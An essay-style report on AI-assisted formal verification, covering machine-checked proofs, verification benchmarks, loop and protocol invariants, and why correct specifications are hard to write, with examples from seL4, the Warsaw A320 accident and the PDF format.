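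No person could check the proof by hand. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean ran it through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Several independently written checkers agreed. Head Topics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives running times of about 28 minutes for Nanoda and a little over three minutes for another checker, con-leche. Lean4Lean also accepted every file, though the reviewer had to raise a computation limit for five of them.

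People still had to check the statement. The reviewer confirmed that the proof established the Riemann hypothesis as mathlib already defined it, and that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a wrong definition. This is Pollack's division of labour on a very large scale. The proof's length did not affect the human work, because the community had already settled the definitions.

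Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Understanding the proof matters less for a program than for mathematics, since users mainly want to know that the program works. But writing proofs by hand was valuable partly because it taught people about the system, and the seL4 team found design errors that way. When a machine finds a proof that nobody reads, users learn little more than that the statement is true.

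### From mathematics to software

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, although nobody has proved it. Many programs have no comparable statement to prove. In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), the computer scientist Bogdan Vasilescu warns that people can't always specify what it means for code to be correct. The article's example is a social media service that has to cope with millions of users. Better proof search doesn't help with such a program until someone specifies what to prove.

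Where a specification does exist, provers have less to build on than in mathematics. Mathlib had over two million lines by 2025, while Tan estimates that there is orders of magnitude less verified code than there is in the mathematical libraries. Proofs therefore have fewer lemmas to reuse, and models have fewer examples to learn from. Bursuc and colleagues think this shortage partly explains the low scores for Verus, a newer language than Dafny, and for Lean, where models had trained mostly on mathematics. Their nine models together solved only 7.6 per cent of the tasks that used a new Lean feature for verifying programs. Still, skill in mathematics seems to carry over to some extent. The start-up Axiom Math says that its prover, which learned from mathematical proofs, also scored well on a benchmark for verifying code.

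The benchmark programs are also much smaller than seL4, which had 8,700 lines. VERINA's reference programs have a median of 9 lines and a maximum of 38, and people can typically solve the vericoding tasks in under 100. In a thesis, Tan built a benchmark from a project to verify a cryptography library used by the messaging service Signal, and the results were weak. Logical Intelligence, however, claims that its prover solved 94 per cent of 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark built from whole code repositories, while Aristotle solved 69 per cent. Tan's results are preliminary and Logical Intelligence's figures are its own, so it's hard to say how far proof search has come on large code bases. De Moura's account of the zlib proof suggests that it can now handle at least some complete libraries.

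Software also changes after it has been verified, and an edit can break proofs far from the edited line, as the seL4 team found. Proofs that rely on automatic solvers can be brittle too, and Ye and colleagues note that they are hard to debug because the solver doesn't show its reasoning. Breakage hardly matters if a machine can find a replacement proof for a few cents. But DafnyBench, the vericoding benchmark and VERINA pose each problem once, so they don't measure the cost of keeping a proof up to date through years of changes.

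### What the scores leave out

People did much of the work behind a high score before any model saw the problem. The VERINA team found that the original descriptions were often too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so it rewrote them. The team also wrote or collected the specifications, tested each one against right and wrong results, and had at least two people review every problem. Even so, Shanker reported 23 problems where the reference program didn't meet the specification. The benchmark's problems also came from widely used sources, so models may have seen similar ones in training.

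Yao's 95 per cent comes from a favourable part of the vericoding benchmark. The 423 tasks are about 7 per cent of the Lean tasks that passed the benchmark's quality checks. Yao chose them for their quality and left out groups of tasks whose specifications came from sources such as machine translations of ordinary-language documentation. That was a sensible way to measure proof search, but a team starting from documentation would face the kind of specification he excluded.

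Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and judged that roughly 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original problems. Where a specification was weak, the models working in Dafny gave trivial solutions. These answers correctly count as successes in proof search, but some of the programs would be useless for solving the original problem.

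Most of the benchmark tasks are also known to have solutions, since their makers started from exercises, puzzles and programs that people had already solved. Real projects often start with a false statement, as seL4 did. A prover that only looks for proofs wastes its effort on a false statement, so Aristotle's 23 disproofs may be more relevant to such projects than its 160 proofs.

Even experts can take a long time to write a statement that a prover could start from. Tan reports that a team of expert mathematicians on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

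## Invariant discovery, and whether it counts as proof or specification

Stating a theorem is specification work and proving it is proof search, but inductive invariants are harder to classify. Tan divides the effort of verification between specification and proof, with no separate category for invariants. An invariant resembles a specification because somebody has to think of it and write it in a formal language, but it also resembles a lemma because its purpose is to make a proof work. Invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in seL4's design proof, so the argument about automated proofs depends heavily on whether they count as specification or proof.

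### A true property that isn't inductive

An inductive invariant has to meet three conditions:

- It holds when the system starts.
- Every step preserves it, so if it holds before a step, it also holds afterwards.
- It implies the property that people want to prove.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a short C program as an example. A variable a starts at 0 and a counter j starts at 1. While j ≤ m, where m is a positive integer, the loop unpredictably adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, then adds 1 to j. The property to prove is that −m ≤ a ≤ m when the loop ends, which is true because a changes by 1 exactly m times.

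The wanted property holds at the start, but it can't serve as the invariant because the loop doesn't preserve it. Suppose m = 3, a = 3 and j = 2. The property holds, the loop has to continue, and the next pass may raise a to 4. The program never reaches that state, since a is either 1 or −1 after one pass. But the second condition covers every state that satisfies the proposed invariant, reachable or not, so the invariant must rule this one out.

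The missing fact links a to the counter: −(j−1) ≤ a ≤ j−1. Every pass preserves this, because it changes a by 1 and raises j by 1. Now the third condition fails, however. The loop ends when j > m, and the invariant doesn't limit how far j can overshoot. If j were m + 5, a could be m + 4. Adding j ≤ m + 1 solves the problem, and the two facts together meet all three conditions:

- **Start.** With a = 0 and j = 1, the facts become 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 and 1 ≤ m + 1.
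- **Step.** A pass happens only if j ≤ m, so the new j is at most m + 1. If a was between −(j−1) and j−1, it is now between −j and j, and j is the new counter minus 1.
- **End.** From j > m and j ≤ m + 1 it follows that j = m + 1, and so −m ≤ a ≤ m.

Checking these conditions took three lines. Finding the two facts is the hard part. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) notes that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve it for every program.

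### What happens if an invariant is wrong

A wrong invariant can't produce a false proof if the tool checks the invariant as well as using it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple design in *Quokka*. Given a program, a desired property p and a proposed invariant q, their tool uses a solver to check whether q holds in every execution of the program, and whether p holds in every execution where q does. If both checks succeed, p always holds, because assuming q excluded no executions.

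In their example, p says that a variable x never equals 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" proves this, since 700 is a multiple of 7. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't help prove p. A false invariant fails the first question. A bad proposal, like a bad proof attempt, therefore only wastes time.

This suggests testing any statement in a verified project by asking what would happen if it were wrong. If a proof would fail, nobody needs to trust the statement. If every proof would still succeed but someone relying on the result could be misled, the statement belongs with the specification, and people have to review it.

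Klein and colleagues sort seL4's invariants into four kinds. Memory invariants require, for example, that kernel objects don't overlap. Typing invariants require that a reference to a thread's control block points to one. Data-structure invariants require that the links in a list match up. Algorithmic invariants, such as the rule that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state, depend on how seL4 works and took most of the proof effort. All four kinds count as proof rather than specification when they serve the main proof. The final theorem, which connects the C code to the abstract specification, doesn't mention them, and the team could not have completed its proof if one had been false.

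The 2009 proof of seL4 treats the kernel's memory as flat, although the hardware translates every address. The team argued informally that this was safe and supported the argument with hand-chosen properties and invariants. Klein and colleagues say that the proof forces them to be complete elsewhere, but nothing obliged them to prove this argument. If they had overlooked a property that the argument needed, every proof would still have succeeded. Somebody therefore has to judge whether those invariants are sufficient.

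The line is harder to see in Dafny and Verus, where programmers write contracts for private helper functions and public ones in the same syntax. If the programmer left the clause about copies out of the inserting step's contract, the proof of the whole insertion sort would fail, so nobody needs to trust that contract. If the programmer then publishes the inserting step in a library, verified programs that call it are still protected, because the verifier requires each of them to prove that its list is in order. But an unverified program can pass in a disordered list, and no tool will report the error.

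Preconditions are especially risky at this boundary because a stronger precondition makes a function easier to verify. If a precondition can never be true, any code will verify. People therefore have to trust whatever lies at the edge of the verified code, namely the contracts of functions that unverified programs call and the assumptions about hardware, networks and outside libraries. The syntax doesn't mark that edge, so a reviewer has to know which code calls which functions. Loop invariants are simpler because no caller relies on them.

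Some tools also use "invariant" for statements that are plainly specifications. In *Specula* (2026), AI agents write invariants for existing system code, and a model checker searches for violations. A wrong invariant could hide a bug or raise a false alarm. For example, an invariant the agents wrote for Etcd-Raft, an implementation of the Raft protocol, doesn't apply to MongoDB, which doesn't follow Raft strictly. The agents must therefore cite evidence for each invariant, such as code, commits or comments.

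### Finding invariants for distributed protocols

Much of the research on finding invariants concerns protocols for computers cooperating over an unreliable network. The best known is Paxos, which lets computers agree on a value even if some of them crash. The team behind IronFleet, a verification project, spent months finding and proving an invariant for Paxos. Later tools searched automatically through many candidate formulas, and one of them, DuoAI, found an invariant for Paxos in minutes.

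These tools saved proof work partly by adding to the work that people have to get right themselves, because developers had to describe the protocol in a restricted logic without arithmetic. Finding substitutes for vote counts and round numbers took creativity and was easier if developers already knew the invariant. A mistake in the protocol's description is also more dangerous than a mistake in an invariant, because the proof may still succeed but apply to the wrong protocol.

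In *Inductive Invariants That Spark Joy*, Zhang, Hance and colleagues avoided the restriction by automating only the easier invariants. They illustrate their tool, Kondo, with two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks participants to vote on a transaction and commits it only if all vote Yes. The property to prove is that if any participant commits, every participant preferred Yes. This is true but not inductive. In a hypothetical state where a Commit message is in transit although one participant preferred No, the property holds because nobody has committed yet, but delivering the message would break it.

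To exclude such states, Zhang and colleagues add six facts. Four are mostly about messages, for example that every vote in the network matches its sender's preference. A tool can derive facts like these from individual steps of the protocol. The other two are about the computers themselves. One is that every computer on the coordinator's list of Yes voters prefers Yes. The other is that if the coordinator has decided to commit, every other computer prefers Yes. Finding these two requires understanding why the protocol works.

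With Kondo, the developer first proves a simpler version of the protocol in which messages arrive instantly, so only facts of the second kind matter. Kondo then generates the version with a network, the routine invariants and a draft of the full proof. Across ten protocols, the number of invariants people had to write fell from 93 to 50. It fell from 6 to 1 for a ring election protocol and from 2 to 0 for three protocols about ownership, but only from 27 to 20 for Paxos. For Paxos, the developers still wrote 557 lines of proof by hand and completed lemmas totalling another 220 lines, compared with 856 lines without Kondo.

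*Basilisk* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) automated much of what Kondo had left to people a year earlier. It traces each variable back to the protocol step that gave it its current value. In two-phase commit, for instance, the coordinator adds a participant to its Yes list only after receiving that participant's vote, which links the list to the participant's preference. On 16 protocols, Basilisk found enough invariants to prove safety with little or no help from developers and without restricting the logic.

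People still had to supply the protocol and the property to prove, and to accept Kondo's model of what can go wrong. Under this model, computers may crash but never send false messages, because Kondo's invariants depend on messages accurately reflecting the sender's state. If a participant were malicious, the proof would remain valid but the protocol could fail.

Language models offer another way to find the harder invariants, but they do poorly when asked for a complete one. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that any gap in a set of clauses invalidates the whole set. If a model got each clause right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a set of 27 clauses, as for Paxos, would be entirely right 58 per cent of the time, and a set of 150 only 5 per cent.

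The paper's tool, IC3Syn, therefore has the model generate one clause at a time. It follows an older algorithm, IC3, which builds a series of increasingly loose descriptions of the states a system can reach in one step, two steps and so on. When a description includes a state that could lead to a violation, the model generates a clause to exclude it. Once two neighbouring descriptions are the same, further steps add no states, and that description is a candidate invariant. The researchers tested the tool on 29 protocols.

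### Language models and loops

The early systems for loops were designed on the assumption that a model's proposals would need a lot of repair. Loopy collected candidate facts from a model, discarded those that failed until the rest could be verified together, and prompted the model to supply what was missing. Lemur treated each proposed invariant as a new goal to prove, using further invariants if necessary, and backtracked when it got stuck. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv broke proposals into pieces and recombined the pieces.

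Wei and colleagues asked whether better models still need this machinery. Quokka doesn't repair proposals and simply puts its two questions to a solver called UAutomizer. They compared the systems on 866 C programs from a verification competition. UAutomizer can find invariants by itself, so they counted only programs that it couldn't settle alone within the same time:

| System | Extra programs settled in 60 seconds | Extra programs settled in 500 seconds |
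|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 1 | 0 |
| Loopy | 0 | 2 |
| Lemur, upgraded to GPT-5.2 | 13 | 2 |
| Clause2Inv, upgraded to GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1 |
| Quokka with GPT-5.2, eight proposals per program | 25 | 3 |

Quokka performed best in a comparison run by its own developers, but with a limit of 500 seconds per program, none of the systems added much to the conventional solver. Models helped more on a set of hard programs from the Lemur project, none of which UAutomizer could settle in ten minutes. Quokka settled 24 of them, and the upgraded Lemur settled 20.

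Li and colleagues' tool, LORIS, solved 445 of 460 C programs, and 47 of another 50 involving non-linear arithmetic, using the older model GPT-4.1. These results look far better than Quokka's, but LORIS relies on a verifier that can't find invariants by itself, so programs that a conventional solver could have handled alone also count as successes. LORIS also handles only programs with a single loop, whereas Quokka's benchmark includes programs with several loops and functions. The two results are compatible. Models can find most invariants for small loops, and older tools can too if given a few minutes.

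The more informative failures are those in which the model restates the property it was meant to help prove. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the solver timed out. In 19, the model had proposed the target property itself as the invariant, and in 4 more it had proposed something almost identical. Only 7 proposals were false. In 6 other cases, the original program contained a false assertion, which no invariant could have proved.

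In the example with a and j, GPT-4o had left out the upper bound on j. When Li and colleagues told it only that its invariants were insufficient, it also offered the property to be proved as an invariant. LORIS gives more specific feedback. It asks the model to explain why its invariants should work, translates the explanation into small logical claims, and checks each with a solver. Here the solver rejected the claim that j > m implies j = m + 1, and the model then added the missing bound.

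### How much of the work falls with proof search

Nearly all the invariant work in seL4 counts as proof search by the test above. If a machine had found the invariants, nobody would have had to read them to trust the main theorem. That supports treating this as work that automated proof could remove, but it doesn't show that machines can already find invariants for a system like seL4. The programs in Quokka's benchmark average 52 lines, and Kondo's proof of Paxos without automation needed 27 invariants. The seL4 team proved over 150, most of them interrelated.

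Object deletion in seL4 shows how invariants depend on each other. Before reusing a block of memory, the kernel must ensure that nothing still refers to it. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel uses a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks that the block's capability has no descendants. This check is safe only because several other invariants hold. Every object that contains references has a capability somewhere, every capability to an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability, and if one object refers to another, the first can be reached from the second. The seL4 team also had to prove that deletion preserves all of these invariants. A tool that looks at one loop or one protocol step at a time would have trouble finding such a set.

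Different styles of proof may make large invariants easier to find. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) replaces the single large invariant in proofs of Paxos and Raft with a series of simpler statements, which could narrow an automatic search, though the paper doesn't guarantee the same for other protocols. When a search fails, people may still have to intervene, and *Scalable, Interpretable Distributed Protocol Verification by Inductive Proof Slicing* (2024) describes a tool whose partial results they can read to diagnose and repair the failed attempt.

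People may also want to read invariants when the proof succeeds. Widder and Moreira, in *How to Write Inductive Invariants*, recommend writing them to learn to think about distributed systems, and a machine can't do that learning for engineers. Klein and colleagues likewise value seL4's invariants as a record of what is true of each data structure in the kernel. A proved invariant is good documentation because it can't be out of date as long as the proof covers the current code, but readers can still misunderstand it. For example, seL4's typing invariant rules out dangling references, which point to something no longer there, only among references that the kernel might use. Some page tables may contain dangling references for a while, so a reader who missed the restriction could wrongly conclude that the kernel never contains any. An engineer who relies on the invariant when changing the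 kernel therefore has to read it as carefully as a specification.

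## What makes a specification correct, and which systems have one

Reading a specification carefully helps only if the reader knows what would make it wrong. As the sorting example showed, it can be too weak and accept wrong behaviour, or too strong and reject good behaviour. For a sort, checking for these two errors is nearly enough, because the list that the program returns is what the user wanted. Most systems have to bring about something outside the computer, often something the computer can't detect. Their specifications therefore rest on assumptions about the world, and one false assumption can make an otherwise correct specification wrong.

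### A turnstile at a zoo

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, 1995) works through a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. A visitor pushes the barrier partway, and it then turns by itself and moves the visitor inside. The control software can detect coins and pushes, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it can't detect anyone entering.

The zoo in Jackson and Zave's example has two requirements. Nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be able to enter. Jackson and Zave allow a specification to mention only events that the software can detect or cause, to constrain only what the software controls, and to depend only on what has already happened. Neither requirement can serve as the specification, because both are about people entering, which the software can neither detect nor cause.

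Getting from the requirements to such a specification takes two facts about the turnstile, which hold whatever the software does:

- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- Nobody can push the barrier while the lock is on.

By the first fact, there are never more entries than pushes, so it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. The second fact lets the software do this by locking the barrier whenever the numbers of pushes and coins are equal. It has time to send the signal because the next visitor can't push until the barrier has finished turning. To meet the other requirement, the software keeps the barrier unlocked whenever there are more coins than pushes.

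The locking rule would be too weak by itself, because software that never unlocked the barrier would satisfy it. A rule that made payments and entries alternate would be too strong because, as Jackson and Zave point out, it would inconvenience a teacher who wants to pay for a whole class and then send the children through. They also had to give up part of what the zoo wanted. No software can guarantee that a paying visitor gets in, since a police cordon might stop the visitor or the visitor might decide not to enter. Jackson and Zave therefore require only that the machine not prevent entry.

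In 1997 the two turned this reasoning into a general account, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Let S be the specification, D the assumptions about the world (their term is "domain knowledge") and R the requirement. The specification does its job if

S ∧ D ⇒ R

The formula means that if the software meets its specification and the assumptions are true, people get what they wanted. Zave calls the environment "the only thing" in requirements, not just the most important one. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from the same paper, adds that programmers must be able to implement the specification directly. Without that condition, anyone could satisfy the formula by copying the requirement and calling it S.

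The formula excludes specifications that are too weak, but not all those that are too strong. Suppose the barrier takes a second to turn and the specification requires the software to lock it within a millisecond. The zoo still gets what it wanted, but the specification rules out good software for no reason. If D is false, the formula guarantees nothing about what will happen.

### The landing at Warsaw

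On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and came to rest on the far side of an earth bank. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records two deaths among the 70 people on board. Daniel Jackson (2018), in *a new way to think about specifications*, a talk by a computer scientist at MIT, uses the accident to ask whether correct software is safe software. He reduces it to three statements, here written out for reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft on the runway but would be dangerous in the air:

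| Role | Statement |
|---|---|
| Requirement (R) | Reverse thrust is unavailable exactly when the aircraft is in the air |
| Specification (S) | Reverse thrust is unavailable exactly when there are no pulses from the wheels |
| Assumption (D) | There are no pulses from the wheels exactly when the aircraft is in the air |

S and D together imply R, and any automatic prover would confirm this instantly. But D was false during that landing, because the aircraft was on the ground before the software had any sign of it. For those seconds the specification was both too weak, because software that withheld reverse thrust on the runway satisfied it, and too strong, because software that allowed reverse thrust would have violated it.

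Jackson's version is a simplification. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched down very lightly, and the left leg of the landing gear was not compressed enough for the computer to treat this as a landing. The reversers and the spoilers (panels on the wings that also help an aircraft to stop) were about nine seconds late. The pilot was flying faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed, because the tower had warned of windshear. The crucial signal was compression of the landing gear rather than the turning wheels in Jackson's version, but the mistake has the same form. The designers had used something the computer could sense as a substitute for "on the ground", and in bad weather the aircraft was on the ground without producing that signal. Even the intended logic took some work to establish. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*,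 Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the braking systems into a formal notation, which helped him identify ambiguities and gaps.

A proof that the braking software met its specification would not have prevented the A320 accident. Proving the whole formula would not have helped either, because the formula was true. Somebody had to know how the aircraft behaves when it lands lightly in gusting wind, and to weigh the alternatives. A looser test for landing would make the brakes available sooner but increase the chance of reverse thrust in the air.

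Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, divides the checking into four questions:

1. Does the program satisfy its specification?
2. Does the specification secure the stated requirements, given the stated assumptions?
3. Have we found all the relevant requirements?
4. Have we found all the relevant facts about the world?

He considers the first question objective enough that a machine might one day answer it, and provers now do. They can answer the second too, but only after somebody has also written the requirements and assumptions in a formal language, which adds to the work of specification. The other two have no formal statement to prove, and their answers can change even if the software doesn't. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens to a password, which assumes that people keep their passwords secret. The system might work well in an office but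 fail completely in a care home where residents can't remember their passwords and share them.

### Quick to write, or impossible?

People disagree widely about how much work will remain once proofs are automated. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He agrees that the challenge will move to the specification, and that reading and writing specifications will still take expertise and careful thought. But he considers writing one "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand", so he counts the change as progress. He imagines AI agents helping by translating between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable.

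The seL4 figures support Kleppmann's comparison of specifications with handwritten proofs, but those proofs take an extraordinary amount of work. A specification could take a thirtieth of that effort and still need more than a team with a deadline will put in. Congdon, who shares most of Kleppmann's hopes, adds on his blog that reviewing a machine-written specification is useless unless the reviewer knows enough to find its flaws, and that very few people do.

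Mike Dodds thinks the problem is worse than a shortage of experts, because outside a few fields no precise and coherent specification can be written at all with current methods. Dodds has worked on proofs for parsers, cryptography and protocols, among other things, since he joined Galois in 2017 (Dodds 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*). In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he imagines being asked for formally verified versions of GCC, a widely used compiler, and of a web browser. Verifying GCC would be absurdly expensive, but researchers have built a verified compiler before and know how to go about it. For the browser, nobody can say what there is to prove.

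Strictly speaking, every program has one precise specification, namely its own code. Dodds is after something that could stand in for the system, so that people could examine the specification instead. He finds that the useful ones often have these characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean, which means that a fairly simple collection of notions is enough to write them.
- People or tools can reason with them to understand the system.
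- There is a clear boundary between the system and everything else, and they describe what happens there.
- The system's designers and users agree that the system should match them.
- They don't change much when the system does.

Compilers, parsers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries fit this description naturally and are also where formal verification has succeeded. Dodds hypothesizes that verifying such a system is "not difficult, merely expensive". He doesn't think these systems were always easy to specify; the tools for doing so took about half a century to develop.

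Most of Dodds's clients don't have a formal specification. Asked for a specification of a giant system, they may produce two slides, or 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose. When Galois finds that the system departs from the document, the client says that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. Writing a formal specification together doesn't go much better, because each question is about a situation the client has never considered. Dodds thinks that a core part of what most systems do obeys some formal specification. Outside that core, it is unclear what the system should do, or whether its designers should even care.

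### The PDF format

Dodds's main evidence is the Portable Document Format (PDF), which ought to be easy to specify because it has a well-maintained standard, a huge supply of example documents, and many programs that read it. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the format on SafeDocs, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Galois worked closely with the PDF Association, which develops the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the purpose.

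In a large collection of PDF files, some clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but most are neither, and the people on the project could not say whether a PDF reader should accept them. This uncertainty arises because people who can't open a document are likely to blame the reader rather than the program that created the file. Every reader is therefore built to attempt repairs on faulty documents, and each does so slightly differently, so the same file may look different in two readers.

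Galois ended up with a formal specification that described neither what existing readers do nor what the team thought readers should do. No fixed rule suits everyone. A rule that accepts only files that follow the standard is too strict for people who need to open other files, while a rule that accepts any file some reader accepts is too lax for people who worry about malicious files.

PDF lacks the fourth characteristic, agreement, even though reading a PDF is a job for a parser and parsers are on Dodds's list of naturally formalizable systems. Agreement depends more on history and commerce than on mathematics. A company could still specify exactly what its own reader does with every file and prove that its code meets that specification. Its customers would then know how that reader behaves, but not whether a file would look the same in another one.

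### Two explanations for unverified software

Kleppmann and Dodds may have different systems in mind. Kleppmann's examples of verified software are an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack, which are all the kinds of systems on Dodds's list. They hardly disagree about those systems, since Dodds expects that if proofs come to take little effort, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and only then get stuck.

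Kleppmann and Dodds disagree about why the rest of the world's software remains unverified. Kleppmann thinks bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would remove them, in part because users bear the cost of the bugs. If so, cheap proofs would lead programmers to verify most other software too, once they got used to the idea. If Dodds is right, proof was never the real obstacle for that software, and making it cheap won't help much.

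Neither Kleppmann nor Dodds has strong evidence. Kleppmann's post is a forecast, and it gives effort figures only for seL4. Dodds relies on one well-documented failure and many conversations with clients, and a firm that does contract research probably sees a disproportionate number of awkward systems. The PDF case is still useful evidence, because the effort of proof can't explain the failure. A capable team spent years on the specification alone, with help from the standard's maintainers, and did not produce one that people accepted.

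The fourth premise of the usual argument, that AI systems won't reduce the work of specification as fast as the work of proof, has to be judged separately for each kind of system. For a compiler or a cryptographic library, it could be true and matter little, because the specification was a small part of the work to begin with. For a browser, specification writers may be unable to produce agreement about what it should do, however much work they put in.

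### Is a detailed specification just code?

Frederick Brooks made a related argument about programming in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which lie in working out exactly what the software should be, and accidental ones, which come from the tools people use to express it. He thought the essential part was harder, and reasoned that if accidental difficulties account for no more than nine tenths of the effort, removing all of them can't make anyone more than ten times as productive. Berry (1997), in *Requirements Iceberg*, found that the essential part had "resisted attack". He compared the problem to drafting a contract that covers every unforeseen situation.

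Handwritten proofs are unusual by this arithmetic. On the narrow count for seL4, they took well over Brooks's nine tenths of the effort, but less than that if the prototype counts as specification work.

Some programmers go further than Brooks and say a specification that leaves nothing open is code. Gabriella Gonzalez defends this view in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using the example of Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. OpenAI published Symphony with a specification in English and invited users to have an agent build their own version from it. Gonzalez found that the specification contained lists of database fields, formulas and long stretches of pseudocode. It was one sixth the size of OpenAI's implementation, but it wasn't enough for Claude Code to build a working version. The Haskell program that Claude Code produced had several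 bugs and, even after the error messages were gone, made no progress on the task of creating an empty repository.

One of the formulas shows where the claim is strongest. After the nth failed attempt, Symphony waits for

min(10,000 × 2^(n−1), cap)

milliseconds, with the cap normally set at five minutes. A programmer would write almost exactly this in the code, so a specification that fixes these delays can't be any shorter. A looser one might require only that the delays never get shorter and never exceed five minutes. But a program that always retried immediately would pass, so the looser version is too weak for anyone who wants to avoid flooding a struggling server.

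The Symphony document had a different purpose from a specification used in a proof, however. An agent building a program from a document has to get every detail from somewhere, and it guesses whatever is missing. A specification for a proof only has to exclude what people would object to, and the code can settle the rest. The difference is measurable in seL4, where Klein and colleagues give the size of all three descriptions in the notation of the proof assistant Isabelle:

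| Description of the kernel | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification (what each operation does) | 4,900 |
| Executable specification (how it does it) | 13,000 |
| C code, translated | 15,000 |

The executable specification is 87 per cent as long as the code, so it nearly fits Gonzalez's description. The abstract specification is only a third as long as the code, but it still fixes the format of every argument and the reporting of every error, so any kernel that meets it will run the same programs. It is shorter because it leaves choices open. For scheduling, it allows the kernel to pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, whereas the executable specification has to search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest, discarding threads that aren't ready.

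Sorting can be specified in four lines, however long the program that does it. Two lines define the counting function, and the clauses about order and copies take one each. Insertion sort is just as short, with two equations for sorting an empty and a non-empty list and two for inserting an element into each kind, so on its own it looks like a better case for Gonzalez. The same specification also covers merge sort and the heavily tuned sorting routines in standard libraries, which can run to hundreds of lines.

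A specification is shorter than the code to the extent that the code contains decisions users don't care about. Kernels, compilers and sorting routines contain many such decisions, because most of their complexity is there to make them fast. In a program made up mainly of screens, prices and business rules, somebody cares about nearly every line, so a full specification may be almost the same as the code.

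Gonzalez also mentions YAML, a data format with an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests. Most implementations still don't follow the specification completely. This is a different problem from PDF's. When programmers agree on a specification but don't meet it, automated proof is a good remedy, provided somebody writes the specification formally.

### Settling for less than a complete specification

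People who want a proof don't have to specify everything a program should do. Dodds gives the example of the borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that rules out memory errors in safe Rust code. Its specification is one short statement that applies to every program, so nobody has to write a new one, and programmers get the guarantee by running the compiler. Few users would find it too strong, since hardly anyone wants a program that corrupts its own memory. It doesn't cover everything people want, since a program that does nothing is also free of memory errors, but no one mistakes it for a complete specification. Dodds compares such partial specifications with tests, which are popular because each is useful immediately and takes the team little effort.

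Other partial properties need more care. Someone verifying a compression library might require that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This property is short to state, and any user would want it. But two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it, so a user who needs smaller files has to check file sizes separately.

When a team replaces an old program, the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. "Returns the same list as insertion sort" is a complete specification for sorting integers, and it can be used to prove a much faster routine correct. The same specification may be too strong for sorting customer records by age, because a faster routine that reorders customers of the same age would fail even if nobody cared about their order. Dodds notes that with a legacy system, any change may count as a violation, whether or not anyone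 wanted the old behaviour.

When an old program serves as the specification, its bugs become part of the specification as well. The seL4 team checked its C code against an executable specification derived from a working prototype. The prototype had been tested a fair amount, but Klein and colleagues report that simple typos made up a surprisingly large share of the bugs found in it during the first proof. If the team had proved only that the C code matched the prototype, the C code would have had to reproduce any typo that affected the prototype's behaviour.

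A more general reply is that nobody has to finish the specification before starting on the program. Brooker (2026), an Amazon Web Services engineer who has spent months promoting development from specifications, accepts much of Dodds's description in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*. He calls specifications complex, changing, internally conflicting and "invariably incomplete", and says that teams very rarely know all their requirements at the start. He proposes revising the specification continually and having AI agents update the code to match. Easterbrook (2004) similarly argued that showing users an early prototype gives them new ideas about what they want, so the work of describing the problem continues throughout the project, and perfecting the description may not be worth the money.

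Most of what Brooker calls specifications is prose that only rarely includes an exact statement in a language such as Lean, so it usually contains nothing to prove. His way of working, in which the specification keeps changing, would have been impractical with handmade proofs. Re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took its team about a person-year, so a team that revised its specification every week could not have kept up. If machines repair the proofs, a team could start with memory safety and add a clause whenever a bug or complaint shows that one is needed. Stability, the last of Dodds's five characteristics, would then matter much less.

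Automating proofs does less to help people agree on what a specification should say. A prover may be able to show that no program can satisfy two of its clauses at once, which is useful to know early. But choosing which clause to drop depends on what people want, and Brooker leaves such conflicts to people.

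## Specification writing as design work

A team that has to choose which of two conflicting clauses to drop is deciding what to build. Some engineers say that such decisions are the point of writing a specification, and that the writing would be worth doing even if nobody proved anything from the result. In the usual argument about automated proofs, by contrast, specification is a burden. If engineers work out their designs by writing specifications, a machine that writes the specifications for them saves time but may also remove much of the benefit.

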